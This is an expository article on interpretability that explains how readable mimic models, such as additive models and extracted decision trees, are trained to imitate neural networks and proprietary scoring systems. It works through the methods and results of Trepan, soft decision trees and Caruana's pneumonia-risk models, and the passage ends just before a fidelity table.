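# Using intelligible models to open up black boxes: deep networks and commercial scoring systems

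## Two kinds of black box and one way to study both

In machine learning, a model is a rule that a computer derives from past examples and uses to turn facts about a new case, such as a patient or a borrower, into a prediction. A black box is a model whose workings people cannot read. Doctors, lenders and judges may have to decide whether to rely on one, and they would like to know which facts raise its predictions and which lower them. One way to find out is to train a second model, simple enough to read, to imitate the black box's outputs. Researchers call the black box the teacher and the second model the student or the mimic model.

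Rich Caruana, a machine-learning researcher at Microsoft, described two kinds of black box on a 2018 Microsoft Research podcast. The first is a modern neural network, which can have hundreds of layers and tens or hundreds of millions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Caruana said that, given all the weights, he could slowly and painfully simulate the whole computation and still not understand it, because the representation is such a poor match for how people think. For this reason, he had once advised against using his own pneumonia network on patients, after a colleague's readable rules from the same data indicated that asthma lowered the risk of death. The second is a score that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime. A company owns the score and charges for it, and courts have several times upheld the company's right to keep it private, so it may be quite simple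 and still be a black box to everyone outside the company.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the same distinction in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She defines a black box as a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary, and says some models are both. An investigator studying a complicated public model at least knows its input variables and its form, but she may not even be able to submit a test case to a simple secret one. Rudin also notes that the owner of a secret formula has a reason to make it complicated, because outsiders could reverse-engineer a very short one.

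### What an investigator can get hold of

The highest level of access covers the weights and the training data. The next level is query access, the ability to submit new inputs and see the outputs. The lowest level is a fixed file of past cases with the teacher's scores attached, which *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) calls audit data. The file in that paper also includes the real outcomes, such as whether a borrower defaulted. It may differ from the data the owner used to train the model, and it may lack some of the features (the recorded facts about each case) that the model takes as input.

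*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the freedom to design inputs, submit them and analyse the outputs. Someone with only audit data has less access than that, so the auditing term can mislead here. In the same paper, white-box access adds the weights, the internal activations and the ability to retrain the model, while outside-the-box access covers documents, code and training data. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), outside researchers can often only query a system, while a company's own staff may see everything.

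Casper and colleagues think the difference matters a great deal. They argue that the space of possible inputs is too large to search, that the auditor's choice of inputs biases the findings, and that queries alone cannot separate a model from the filters around it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, found more mixed results in simulations. They trained neural networks to audit other models, and varied the depth of access, the number of queries and the size of the auditing network. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access did when estimating the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. But access to the internal layers was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped in the response to a different input.

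The audited classifiers in both of those tests were small, so I would not carry the exact trade-offs over to a commercial product.

The direction of the result still matters for mimic models, which use only a black box's inputs and outputs. More records can therefore make up for not seeing inside it, but a mimic doesn't protect against an owner who tampers with the outputs.

### How to build a mimic

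The procedure has six steps.

1. Collect inputs that resemble the cases on which the teacher works. Ba and Caruana, in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, found that copying works best with a very large set of inputs, and with inputs outside the teacher's own training set, where the teacher is likely to have fitted accidents of the data.
2. Run every input through the teacher and record the output. With audit data, the owner or the owner's customer has already done this.
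3. Discard the original labels, meaning the record of what really happened in each case.
4. Fit an intelligible model, one whose full rule a person can read, to the teacher's outputs.
5. Compare the mimic with the teacher on cases held out of step 4. A flexible mimic can memorise the cases it was fitted to, so agreement on those proves little.
6. Read the mimic.

Step 4 usually means minimising the average squared gap between the two models, as Tan and colleagues do. If the teacher gives case $i$ the score $s_i$, the mimic gives it $m_i$, and there are $n$ cases, the quantity to minimise is

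$$\frac{(s_1-m_1)^2+(s_2-m_2)^2+\dots+(s_n-m_n)^2}{n}$$

A score is a better target than a yes or no because it also shows how close the decision was. For yes/no questions, researchers often copy the log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, instead of the probability $p$. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 differ by only 0.009, but their log-odds are 4.6 and 6.9, so a mimic trained on log-odds has to reproduce a difference that would barely affect the error of one trained on probabilities. Ba and Caruana tried several targets, and this kind worked best.

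None of the six steps depends on why the teacher is opaque, which is why one method serves for both kinds of black box.

### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity is how closely the mimic matches the teacher, while accuracy is how well a model predicts the real outcome. For example, a letting company might have a secret model that estimates monthly rents but is out of date, so that every estimate is now 300 too low. A mimic that matched this model exactly would have perfect fidelity, but its estimates would also be 300 too low.

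| Flat | Teacher's estimate | Mimic's estimate | Actual rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 910 | 1,200 |
| B | 1,100 | 1,090 | 1,400 |
| C | 1,000 | 1,010 | 1,300 |
| D | 1,400 | 1,390 | 1,700 |

The usual measure is the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error across all cases. The mimic's estimates differ from the teacher's by 10 every time, so its RMSE against the teacher is 10. They differ from the actual rents by 290 or 310, so its RMSE against the rents is about 300. The mimic is therefore excellent for a tenant who wants to know how the company arrives at its estimates, but no use for finding out what a flat costs.

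On real data too, a mimic can copy its black box more closely but predict actual outcomes less well. In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) trained a small and a large neural network to predict bicycle rentals, with RMSEs of 0.60 and 0.38, and then fitted a readable mimic to each. The small network's mimic was the closer copy (0.64 against 0.92) but predicted actual rentals slightly less well (1.00 against 0.98). A simpler network is easier to copy, but the mimic also copies its mistakes.

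The AUC is a common measure of accuracy for yes/no outcomes. It is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose two tenants who later paid late had risk scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and three who paid on time had 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The late payer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one late and one punctual tenant, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, halving every score would leave it unchanged, so it is a poor test of whether a mimic reproduces the teacher's actual scores.

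Rudin doubts that even high fidelity is enough. A perfect mimic would make the teacher unnecessary, so in practice a mimic must sometimes be wrong. If it agrees with the teacher 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and nobody can be sure which ones. It can also match the teacher's outputs while relying on different features. If the letting company's model uses the number of rooms but the investigator's file records only floor area, the mimic will assign a price to floor area, even though floor area is not an input to the teacher.

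Both objections are sound, but the first matters most when a person wants the reason for one decision. An investigator looking for a pattern across thousands of cases can submit test cases to check whether the teacher behaves as the mimic suggests, provided she has query access and not just audit data. The objection about features applies to every use, because a mimic describes how the teacher's outputs vary with the recorded facts but does not show what calculation produces them.

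### Additive models

Short decision trees and lists of rules are intelligible, but much of the later work on mimics relies on additive models. An additive model gives each feature its own curve, reads one number off each curve, and sums the numbers:

$$\hat{F}(x) = h_0 + h_1(x_1) + h_2(x_2) + h_3(x_3)$$

Here $h_0$ is a baseline and each $h_i$ is the curve for one feature, its feature shape. For the letting company, take a baseline of 1,000 and these points on three invented curves:

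| Feature | Value and contribution | Value and contribution | Value and contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 30 m²: −250 | 50 m²: 0 | 80 m²: +300 |
| Walk to the station | 5 min: +80 | 15 min: 0 | 30 min: −60 |
| Year of construction | 1890: +90 | 1970: −110 | 2020: +120 |

The estimate for an 80 m² flat, half an hour from the station, in a block from 1970, is 1,000 + 300 − 60 − 110 = 1,130. For the same flat in a building from 1890, the estimate is 1,330. This difference of 200 is the same whatever the flat's size or location, so a reader can study one curve at a time. The curve for the year of construction falls and then rises, which a straight line can't show. A single importance number for the feature would also hide this shape, because the three contributions average about +33, which doesn't show the dip at 1970.

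When the output is a probability, the curves add up to log-odds, which a standard formula converts to a probability. Statisticians invented these models in the late 1980s and preferred smooth, simple curves. Caruana's group fits them with modern machine-learning methods that allow jumps and bends. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models*, Caruana claims that a version that includes pairs of features is as accurate as full-complexity models, though on the podcast he limited the claim to certain kinds of problems. Rudin likewise finds little difference in accuracy between simple and complex models on tables of meaningful features, but grants that deep networks have a major advantage on images.

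Separate curves cannot express an interaction, which is an effect that depends on two or more features together. Suppose a fifth-floor flat without a lift rents for 100 less, and neither the floor nor the lift matters otherwise. With equal numbers of ground-floor and fifth-floor flats, half of each with a lift, the best-fitting pair of curves adds 50 for a lift on either floor, although a lift makes no difference to rent on the ground floor. Every estimate is then off by 25. Tan and colleagues describe the same behaviour in mimics of neural networks, in which the curves capture the part of an interaction that a sum can approximate and the rest remains as error. A joint term for floor and lift would remove the error, but the reader would then have to interpret a surface instead of two curves.

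An additive mimic is a global explanation, since one set of curves covers every case the teacher might score. LIME and SHAP, two widely used tools, give local explanations. They explain one prediction at a time, often more accurately for that case, but these explanations may not combine into a consistent picture of the whole model.

### From compression to explanation

Training one model on another's outputs is now called distillation, and for years its main purpose was speed. Caruana traces the idea to a graduate student in the early 1990s who trained a decision tree to mimic a neural network so that people could understand it. His own group at Cornell later used the method because their most accurate predictors were ensembles, large collections of models that vote, which were too slow for many uses. In 2006 Cristian Bucila, Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil trained single small networks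 to imitate the ensembles and called this model compression. Ba and Caruana report that the small networks had 1,000 times fewer parameters and were often just as accurate.

Ba and Caruana then turned to speech recognition. A network with one hidden layer of about 8,000 units got 23.1% of speech sounds wrong when trained on the original labels. A network of similar size that learned from the outputs of nine deep networks got 21.6% wrong, slightly better than a deep network with about as many parameters (21.9%). They concluded that the complexity of a learned function is distinct from the size of the model that first learned it. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to fit a readable model to an unreadable one, although their shallow network was itself unreadable, with about 12 million parameters.

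The name distillation comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, who also wanted models that needed less computation to run. On images of handwritten digits, their large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. In another test, they removed every 3 from the examples used for copying. After they corrected one number in the smaller network, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, though it had seen none in training. The large network's probabilities for images of other digits had given it enough information, because they show, for example, how much a particular 2 looks like a 3.

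*Explainable Deep Learning*, a field guide from 2020, treats distillation as a class of explanation methods, with Hinton's as one specific form. Distilling a model to explain it calls for different training than distilling it for use in a product. Hinton and colleagues got better results when they trained the student partly on the correct labels, because a small model cannot match its teacher exactly and it helps if it errs toward the right answer. This improves a product but is a defect for an investigator, because a student that corrects the teacher's mistakes also hides them.

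## Decision trees extracted from neural networks

Decision trees were among the earliest mimics meant for human readers. Each internal node of a decision tree holds one question about a case, such as whether a patient is over 60. The answer determines which branch to follow, and the leaf at the end of the path gives the prediction. A reader can explain a prediction by listing the questions on its path.

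Trees are limited differently from the small networks that Hinton and colleagues trained. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) groups trees with other student models whose form, not size, limits what they can copy. However many nodes an ordinary tree has, it can only divide the cases into boxes and give every case in a box the same answer.

### Trepan

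A standard tree-growing program starts with all the training cases, picks the question that best separates the classes, and repeats this on each branch. It soon runs short of cases. Splitting 303 patients evenly four times in succession leaves about 19 at each node, and a question chosen on 19 patients may reflect chance. A tree trained to mimic a neural network can avoid this problem, because the network can label as many invented cases as the investigator wants. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced Trepan, a program that relies on these extra cases.

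Trepan first replaces the labels of the training cases with the network's predictions. It uses at least 1,000 cases to choose the question at each node, and generates the rest when too few real ones reach that node. A generated case must match every answer on the path to the node. Within those limits, Trepan draws each feature at random from that feature's own distribution in the training data, and the network assigns the class. Because Trepan draws the features separately, it can produce combinations that hardly exist, such as a 30 m² flat with five bedrooms, and the tree then partly describes how the network classifies such cases.

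Most programs finish one branch before they start the next. Trepan grows its tree best-first, which means that it always splits the node where it could gain the most fidelity. It ranks each node $n$ by

$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n))$$

where reach is the estimated share of all cases that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. If 40% of cases reach a node and the tree is right about the network on 95% of them, the node scores 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. A node that only 10% of cases reach, with 70% agreement, scores 0.03, so Trepan splits it first.

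Trepan's questions can also count conditions. An m-of-n split asks whether at least *m* out of *n* conditions hold. With three yes/no features *a*, *b* and *c*, the split 2-of-{*a*, not *b*, *c*} is true when

(*a* and not *b*) or (*a* and *c*) or (not *b* and *c*).

A tree with one condition per node needs five nodes to express this. To find such a split, Trepan starts with the best single condition and adds others one at a time, each time either keeping *m* the same or raising it by one. It does not let a feature appear in two "or" splits on the same path, because it could then be hard to generate a case that satisfies them all.

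Trepan ends a branch when its queries to the network establish, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of the cases at the node share a class. The user also limits the size of the whole tree. Craven and Shavlik set this limit at 15 internal nodes.

They tested Trepan on networks with a single hidden layer of at most 40 units, tiny even by the standards of the next decade. The tasks were to detect heart disease, to recognise two kinds of DNA sequence, and to classify members of Congress by their votes. For comparison, they trained C4.5, a standard decision-tree program, on the original labels. The percentages below are for cases that were not used to train the networks or the trees.

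| Task (number of examples) | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | Trepan accuracy | Trepan fidelity | C4.5 nodes | Trepan nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease (303) | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| DNA promoters (468) | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA (20,000) | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Congressional votes (435) | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 20.1 | 11.2 |

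Trepan's trees beat C4.5's on all four tasks, although the difference on promoters could be due to chance. A third program, which used m-of-n splits but learned from the original labels, did better than C4.5 on two tasks and worse on the other two. Trepan's advantage therefore seems to come from learning from the network's outputs rather than from using m-of-n splits. Node counts somewhat understate the size of Trepan's trees, because one node can hold several conditions. Its promoter tree had 23.8 conditions to C4.5's 11.2, but its tree for protein-coding DNA still had only 36 to C4.5's 155.

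The fidelity figures need a baseline, since any two accurate models agree most of the time. On the votes, the network misclassified 7.8% of members and C4.5's tree misclassified 10.8%. Because there were only two parties, the two models could disagree on at most 18.6% of members, so C4.5's tree matched the network at least 81.4% of the time despite being grown without it. Craven and Shavlik did not report how often C4.5's trees agreed with the networks, so it is hard to tell how much of Trepan's 95.9% fidelity comes from copying the network. On promoters, Trepan's tree matched the true labels more often than it matched the network.

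Trepan makes no assumptions about how the network works inside. It would run on any model that can be queried, including a commercial one, but not on a fixed file of audit data.

### Soft decision trees

Questions about single features suit a table of medical measurements much better than an image, where one pixel means little. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, let every node look at the whole image. Node $i$ multiplies each pixel by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability of sending the image to the right:

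$$p_i(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(x \cdot w_i + b_i)}}$$

If the first node sends an image to the right with probability 0.9 and the next does the same with probability 0.8, the leaf they lead to has a path probability of 0.72. Each leaf stores a fixed set of probabilities for the ten digits, and the tree's answer comes from the leaf with the highest path probability. Averaging over all the leaves was slightly more accurate, but explaining the answer for a single image would then involve every node in the tree.

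These probabilities vary smoothly with the weights, so Frosst and Hinton could fix the size of the tree in advance and train all its nodes together, as one trains a neural network. They penalized nodes that sent nearly all inputs down the same branch, because training tended to stall at those nodes. The training targets combined the true labels with the network's probabilities for each class.

A tree with eight levels of questions classified handwritten digits with 94.45% accuracy when trained on the labels alone and 96.76% when trained on the combined targets. The network's accuracy was 99.21%, so the combined targets closed about half of the gap. On measurements of printed letters, training with the networks closed less of the gap. The tree's accuracy rose from 78.0% to 81.0%, compared with 95.9% for the group of networks used to train it. When predicting the final result of the game Connect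 Four from board positions, the tree improved from 78.63% to 80.60%.

These are accuracies from 2017, and Frosst and Hinton gave no figures for fidelity. The letter results limit how high it could be, because the tree got 19% of letters wrong and its teachers only 4.1%, so they disagreed on at least 14.9%. Frosst and Hinton wanted a tree to replace the network, so they had good reason to include the true labels in the targets, but someone investigating the network would leave them out.

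It is also debatable how readable a soft tree is. One with eight levels has 255 internal nodes, and for these digits each node has 784 weights, one per pixel. Some of the weights make sense when displayed as pictures. In a smaller tree, one node distinguished 3s from 8s by the pixels in the two places where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. In the Connect Four tree, the first node separated games played at the edges of the board from games played in the centre. If a node's weights were for age, blood pressure and a dozen other measurements, they would not form a picture that could be read this way.

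### Inventing more realistic cases

*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) returns to questions about one feature at a time and improves how the invented cases are generated. It models the training data as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, so that values which occur together in the data also tend to occur together in the invented cases. To split a node, the program draws new cases from the part of this distribution that satisfies the conditions on the path to the node, has the black box label them, and picks the question that makes the labels on each side as uniform as possible. An older method, born-again trees, samples from the whole distribution and discards cases that don't reach the node, which leaves very few for the deeper nodes.

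Their main comparison was with CART, another standard tree program, which they trained on the black box's answers for the original training cases. Both trees therefore mimicked the black box, but only theirs learned from invented cases. Their tree had higher fidelity on all twelve tasks, by widely varying margins. For classifiers they measured fidelity with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses. On a prostate cancer dataset with only 97 patients, CART scored 0.818 and their tree 0.900 at copying a random forest (a large collection of trees that vote). On a skin disease dataset with 366 patients, the scores were 0.967 and 0.970. The larger gain on the prostate data fits the expectation that invented cases help most where real ones are scarce.

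A small difference in fidelity can mean a large difference in performance, because fidelity counts every disagreement with the original model equally, even though some do more harm than others. In *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017), a workshop paper, the same three researchers trained a decision tree to copy a program that balances a pole on a moving cart. Their tree chose the same move as the program 86.8% of the time, and CART's tree did so 83.8% of the time. When each tree had to balance the pole itself, theirs scored 190.0 and CART's scored 35.6, compared with 200 for the original program.

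The workshop paper also shows that a mimic can be used to find a mistake in a model's inputs. The researchers trained random forests to predict whether breast cancer would return within 24 months, and deliberately left in the time until it returned, which reveals the answer. They extracted ten trees of seven nodes each. That time appeared in all ten trees and was the first split in six.

Bastani and colleagues proved that, as the number of invented cases grows, their tree approaches the one that the same step-by-step procedure would produce with unlimited data. With enough cases, the tree therefore depends little on which ones happened to be sampled. The proof does not guarantee that a tree small enough to read will closely match the black box.

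### Size, instability and comparison

A tree must be large to reproduce a teacher that adds up many small effects. Suppose that ten yes/no features each raise a score by some amount, and that no two combinations give the same total. An additive model describes this teacher with eleven numbers, a baseline and one for each feature. A tree needs a separate leaf for each of the 1,024 combinations, and a smaller tree can only approximate the teacher. Craven and Shavlik included the size limit in Trepan for this reason, and warned that in some fields describing a network accurately might take a very large tree.

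*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) distils neural networks that control a group of cooperating agents into decision trees. Each agent's tree has about 1,800 internal nodes when paths are limited to 15 questions, and about 4,200 when the limit is 20. The paper summarises the trees by counting how often each feature appears, and the distance to the nearest target accounts for 18% of the splits. A computer can check properties of trees this large, but no one will read them from top to bottom. The trees that people have read successfully were much smaller. Bastani and colleagues used a tree with 31 nodes when they tested 46 graduate students on their understanding of various mimics, and the students did at least as well with trees as with lists of rules.

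Small changes in the data can also give a different tree. If two questions are almost equally good at the first node, a few cases determine which is chosen, and everything below depends on that choice. Bastani and colleagues measured this by extracting ten trees from the same random forest, a model of diabetes risk, with new random samples each time. On average, 52% of the nodes in matching positions had the same question and threshold when each choice was based on 2,000 samples, and 67% did with 20,000. For the born-again method, the figures were 22% and 25%. Even in the best case, a third of the questions changed although the black box had not, which is a reason not to attach much meaning to any one threshold.

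The same flexibility makes it hard to compare two trees. Take the rule from the letting example that a fifth-floor flat without a lift rents for 100 less. One tree can split on the floor first and then, for fifth-floor flats, on the lift. Another can split on the lift first and then, for flats without one, on the floor. The two trees give the same answer for every flat, but their splits are in a different order. Two additive models are easier to compare because a reader can overlay their curves and see the gap. Tan and colleagues point out a related drawback of trees, which is that the effect of a feature is spread over all the branches that use it, whereas an additive model directly gives an importance figure for each feature.

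Comparison is still possible if it is limited to the top levels of the trees. In the workshop paper, Bastani and colleagues trained ten neural networks to identify the origin of wines, and about half performed badly. They looked at only the top three levels of a tree extracted from each network. The feature "chlorides" appeared almost exclusively in trees from the bad networks, and in none from the good ones.

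### Where trees do better

The rule about the lift also shows the main strength of trees, which is that they can represent interactions. The best pair of additive curves was off by 25 for every flat, but a tree represents the rule exactly with two questions. In *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018) found that explanations with interactions, such as trees, tend to be more accurate than additive ones, although large trees overwhelmed users.

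Bastani and colleagues used extracted trees to look for unequal treatment. They extracted ten trees from random forests that predicted students' grades, and gender appeared in seven of them, always below questions about other grades. In five of the seven, gender mattered for students who had scored under 8.5 out of 20 in another class. In two of the trees, a subgroup with fewer than 40% of the students accounted for about two-thirds of gender's total effect on the predictions. A single importance figure or additive curve for gender would have hidden these differences between subgroups.

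### When a network can become a tree

None of these experiments shows which networks a small tree can copy. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) gives sufficient conditions. Boix-Adserà does not expect a small tree to be able to copy an arbitrary network, so the conditions require structure in the network itself. For inputs made up of yes/no features, the conditions are as follows.

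1. The network computes the same function as some small tree, even though nothing in its weights looks like a tree.
2. The investigator can see the network's activations, the values of its internal units for each input.
3. For every path that starts at the top of the hidden tree, some weighted sum of the activations equals 1 when an input meets all the conditions on the path, and 0 otherwise. The weights in the sum must not be too large.
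4. Either every combination of features is equally likely, or the tree is shallow. For other distributions of inputs, the guaranteed running time grows exponentially with depth.

Boix-Adserà calls the third condition the linear representation hypothesis and cites extensive evidence that trained networks often represent important features this way. Under these conditions, his algorithm recovers the tree in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. It starts with single conditions and keeps those it can read off the activations with a weighted sum. It extends each of these by one more condition, tests again, and then assembles the best tree from the combinations that passed. Only a limited number of combinations can pass, which keeps the search manageable.

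The second condition matters most to outsiders. Finding the tree from queries alone is NP-hard in general, so there is probably no method that is fast in every case. Trepan and the method of Bastani and colleagues avoid this difficulty by building a tree one question at a time, without guaranteeing that it is the smallest or most faithful one.

Boix-Adserà tested the algorithm on networks that had learned random trees over 100 yes/no features. For five trees of depth five, a narrow search recovered trees that were right on 69% to 81% of inputs. The widest search tested about 0.02% of the possible combinations and recovered four trees that were right on 100% of inputs, to the nearest percent, and one that was right on 97%. The first condition was likely to hold because a tree had generated all the training data. The results show that the third can also hold in such networks. It is not yet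 known whether a network trained on hospital records meets either condition.

Boix-Adserà also proved that, where a perfect copy is possible, the number of inputs needed for a close copy depends only on the accepted error and risk of failure, not on the size of the models. The result does not account for computing time or show that repeated runs will produce the same copy. He cites two other studies in which repeated runs gave the same copy only with a significant amount of data.

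Some simple functions have no small decision tree. In *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization*, Le and Weber (2026) prove this for a function that determines whether one point of a network can be reached from another in at most two steps. For example, an air traveller might want to know whether a destination can be reached with at most one change of plane. A short program can check each possible stopover in turn. But each stopover can fail in two ways, because the first flight or the second is missing, and a tree needs a separate branch for each combination of failures. With 30 possible stopovers, that is more than a billion leaves. Even if a neural network computed the answer perfectly and its activations could be inspected, no tree of practical size would match it. Le and Weber therefore distil into a graph neural network, which repeats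 the same small rule at every point, though they guarantee efficiency only when the number of points is fixed.

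## A neural network that predicts deaths from pneumonia

A tree needs many leaves to copy a teacher model that adds up small effects. The risk of dying from pneumonia may be close to a sum of this kind, since age, breathing rate, blood chemistry and other illnesses each contribute to it, and additive models suit it better than trees do. Caruana came to work on additive models because of a neural network that he had trained to predict pneumonia deaths and then advised his colleagues not to use.

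### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers from several institutions compared ways to predict which pneumonia patients would die. About one in ten patients died. The plan was to admit patients with a high predicted risk and send the rest home with antibiotics. Home treatment costs less and is safer for these patients, because hospitals are dangerous, particularly for people with weak immune systems.

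Caruana was a graduate student at the time, and his neural network was the most accurate model. Caruana, Lou and colleagues report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that its AUC on one set of patients was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an older method that gives each feature a single weight. On a second set of patients, the network's lead was only about 0.02.

A friend of Caruana's at another university was using the same data to train a program that learned if-then rules. The rules were less accurate than the network, but people could read them, and one said that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. The project's doctors consider asthma a serious danger to anyone with pneumonia, but Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that they thought the pattern was probably real.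 People with asthma pay attention to their breathing, so they notice trouble early and see a doctor sooner. Hospitals then treat them aggressively, often in intensive care. On the Microsoft Research podcast, Caruana put their chance of dying at almost half that of other patients.

The rule correctly described patients who had received this care, but using it to decide who should receive the care would be dangerous. A hospital that sent asthmatics home because of their low predicted risk would take away the treatment that had made their risk low. Testing the network on more patients from the same data could not have exposed the problem, because those patients had received the same care and a model that rates asthmatics as low-risk does better on them. Caruana expects a corrected model to be less accurate on the test data but safer in real use.

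The asthma problem alone would not have ruled out the network, because the team could have retrained it without asthmatic patients, removed the asthma feature, or recorded every asthmatic as a death. Caruana worried more about patterns that the rule program had missed, because nobody would know to correct them. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive aggressive treatment for pneumonia, so the network could have learned that pregnancy lowers risk and recommended sending them home. The team chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the team could correct it by changing one weight from negative to positive or zero.

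### The same patients twenty years later

For the 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues returned to the second set of patients, which records 46 features for each of 14,199 people, 1,542 of whom died. Their program first fits one curve per feature. It then searches the remaining errors for pairs of features that matter jointly, and adds a term for each of the strongest. It kept ten of the 1,035 possible pairs, which gave a model with 56 terms. The researchers fitted the model to a hundred random resamples of the patients and used the spread of the results to draw error bars on each curve.

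They also tried the method on a much larger problem, predicting whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. The training set had about 196,000 patients and 3,956 features. The AUCs on test patients were as follows.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
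| Additive model, single features | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

This comparison does not include a neural network. A lead of about 0.02 over logistic regression would put the 1990s network at roughly 0.86 on the pneumonia patients. To two decimal places, that fits Caruana's claim that the new model is as accurate as the old network.

Caruana checked the curve for asthma first, and asthma lowered the predicted risk, as he had expected. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered it too. In his talks, Caruana adds heart disease, which according to the podcast lowered the risk even more than asthma did. He again attributes this to care. Someone who had a heart attack a year ago and wakes up with a tight chest may be in an ambulance within the hour, and goes to the front of the queue at the hospital. The doctors find that it is only pneumonia and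 treat it aggressively because of the patient's history. The rule program of the 1990s had found nothing about chest pain or heart disease, so these were the kind of undetected patterns that had worried Caruana. His explanation is a guess, though, and the 2015 paper recommends further investigation before anyone edits the terms for lung disease and chest pain.

Other curves showed how hospitals had recorded the data. Heart rate was recorded as zero for 91% of patients, which meant that it was normal or that nobody had measured it, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Risk was also lower for patients who had no blood urea nitrogen test, which can show kidney damage, presumably because doctors don't order it for people who look healthy. *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (Caruana, 2017), a set of slides, adds that the model predicts a lower risk at age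 105 than at 95.

A doctor can delete the asthma term from an additive model or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Whether to do so depends on the model's purpose. An insurer that only wants to forecast deaths should keep the term, because asthmatics die less often under existing care. Caruana advises against removing asthma from the data before training, even for a hospital, because related features such as wheezing could then carry part of the effect and make it harder to notice or correct.

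### Had the network learned the rule?

Caruana's accounts differ on how certain it is that the networks had learned the asthma rule. The 2015 paper says they "certainly" had, the slides say "probably", and on the podcast Caruana said he assumed so. The indirect evidence is strong. Three different kinds of model learned the pattern from the project's data, and a network that missed it would have been somewhat less accurate. Anyone with the network could test this directly by changing only the asthma entry in each patient's record and comparing the outputs.

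A mimic could also show whether the network had learned the asthma rule. Tan and colleagues trained new networks on the same 14,199 patients and made mimics of them, but neither their 2018 paper nor the later journal version mentions asthma. The claim that the original network had learned the rule is therefore still an inference from other models trained on the same data.

### Fitting curves to a network

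For each dataset, Tan and colleagues trained a large network and a small one. The large network had two hidden layers of 512 units each and was the most accurate they could find; deeper networks fitted the training data better but did worse on new cases. The small network had one hidden layer of 8 units. The researchers then fitted additive models to the networks' outputs by minimising the average squared difference between the two. For yes/no outcomes, these outputs were log-odds, or logits.

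They built the curves in two ways. In the first, a program cycles through the features many times. For each feature, it fits a small decision tree to the remaining error, using only that feature, and adds the result to the feature's curve. It repeats this process on resampled data and averages the results, because single trees vary a lot. The second way uses splines, smooth curves made of joined cubic pieces, with a penalty for wiggling. Trees adapt better to sudden jumps, while splines are less likely to follow noise where there are few cases.

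Both versions only need the network to score the training cases once. For comparison, the researchers tested three other ways to get one curve per feature from a network.

- Partial dependence sets a feature to the same value in every record, averages the network's outputs, and repeats this for other values.
- SHAP divides each single prediction among the features. To get a curve, the researchers averaged a feature's share over all cases with the same value of that feature.
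- The gradient method multiplies the value of a feature by the slope of the network's output with respect to it, and then averages in the same way as for SHAP.

Adding up the curves from any of these methods gives a prediction for every case, so each method can be tested in the same way as a mimic.

### Results on four datasets

Besides Pneumonia, the datasets include Magic (19,000 telescope readings to classify), Loan (42,506 loans from an online lender, each with a numerical risk score to predict) and FICO (9,861 credit records, with default as the outcome). A fifth, on bicycle rentals, has strong interactions and shows the limits of additive mimics. The next table gives the accuracy of the large network and of each explanation of it, measured by AUC on a scale of 100 (higher is better) or, for Loan, by RMSE (lower is better).

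| | Pneumonia (AUC) | FICO (AUC) | Magic (AUC) | Loan (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large network | 82.18 | 79.37 | 94.06 | 1.91 |
| Mimic, trees | 82.24 | 79.42 | 90.75 | 2.35 |
| Mimic, splines | 82.12 | 79.51 | 90.58 | 2.34 |
| Partial dependence | 82.15 | 79.47 | 82.78 | 4.31 |
| Averaged SHAP | 82.31 | 79.36 | 88.98 | 5.10 |
| Averaged gradients | 81.88 | 79.28 | 80.95 | 6.04 |

Fidelity, measured as RMSE against the network's own outputs, separates the methods more clearly.

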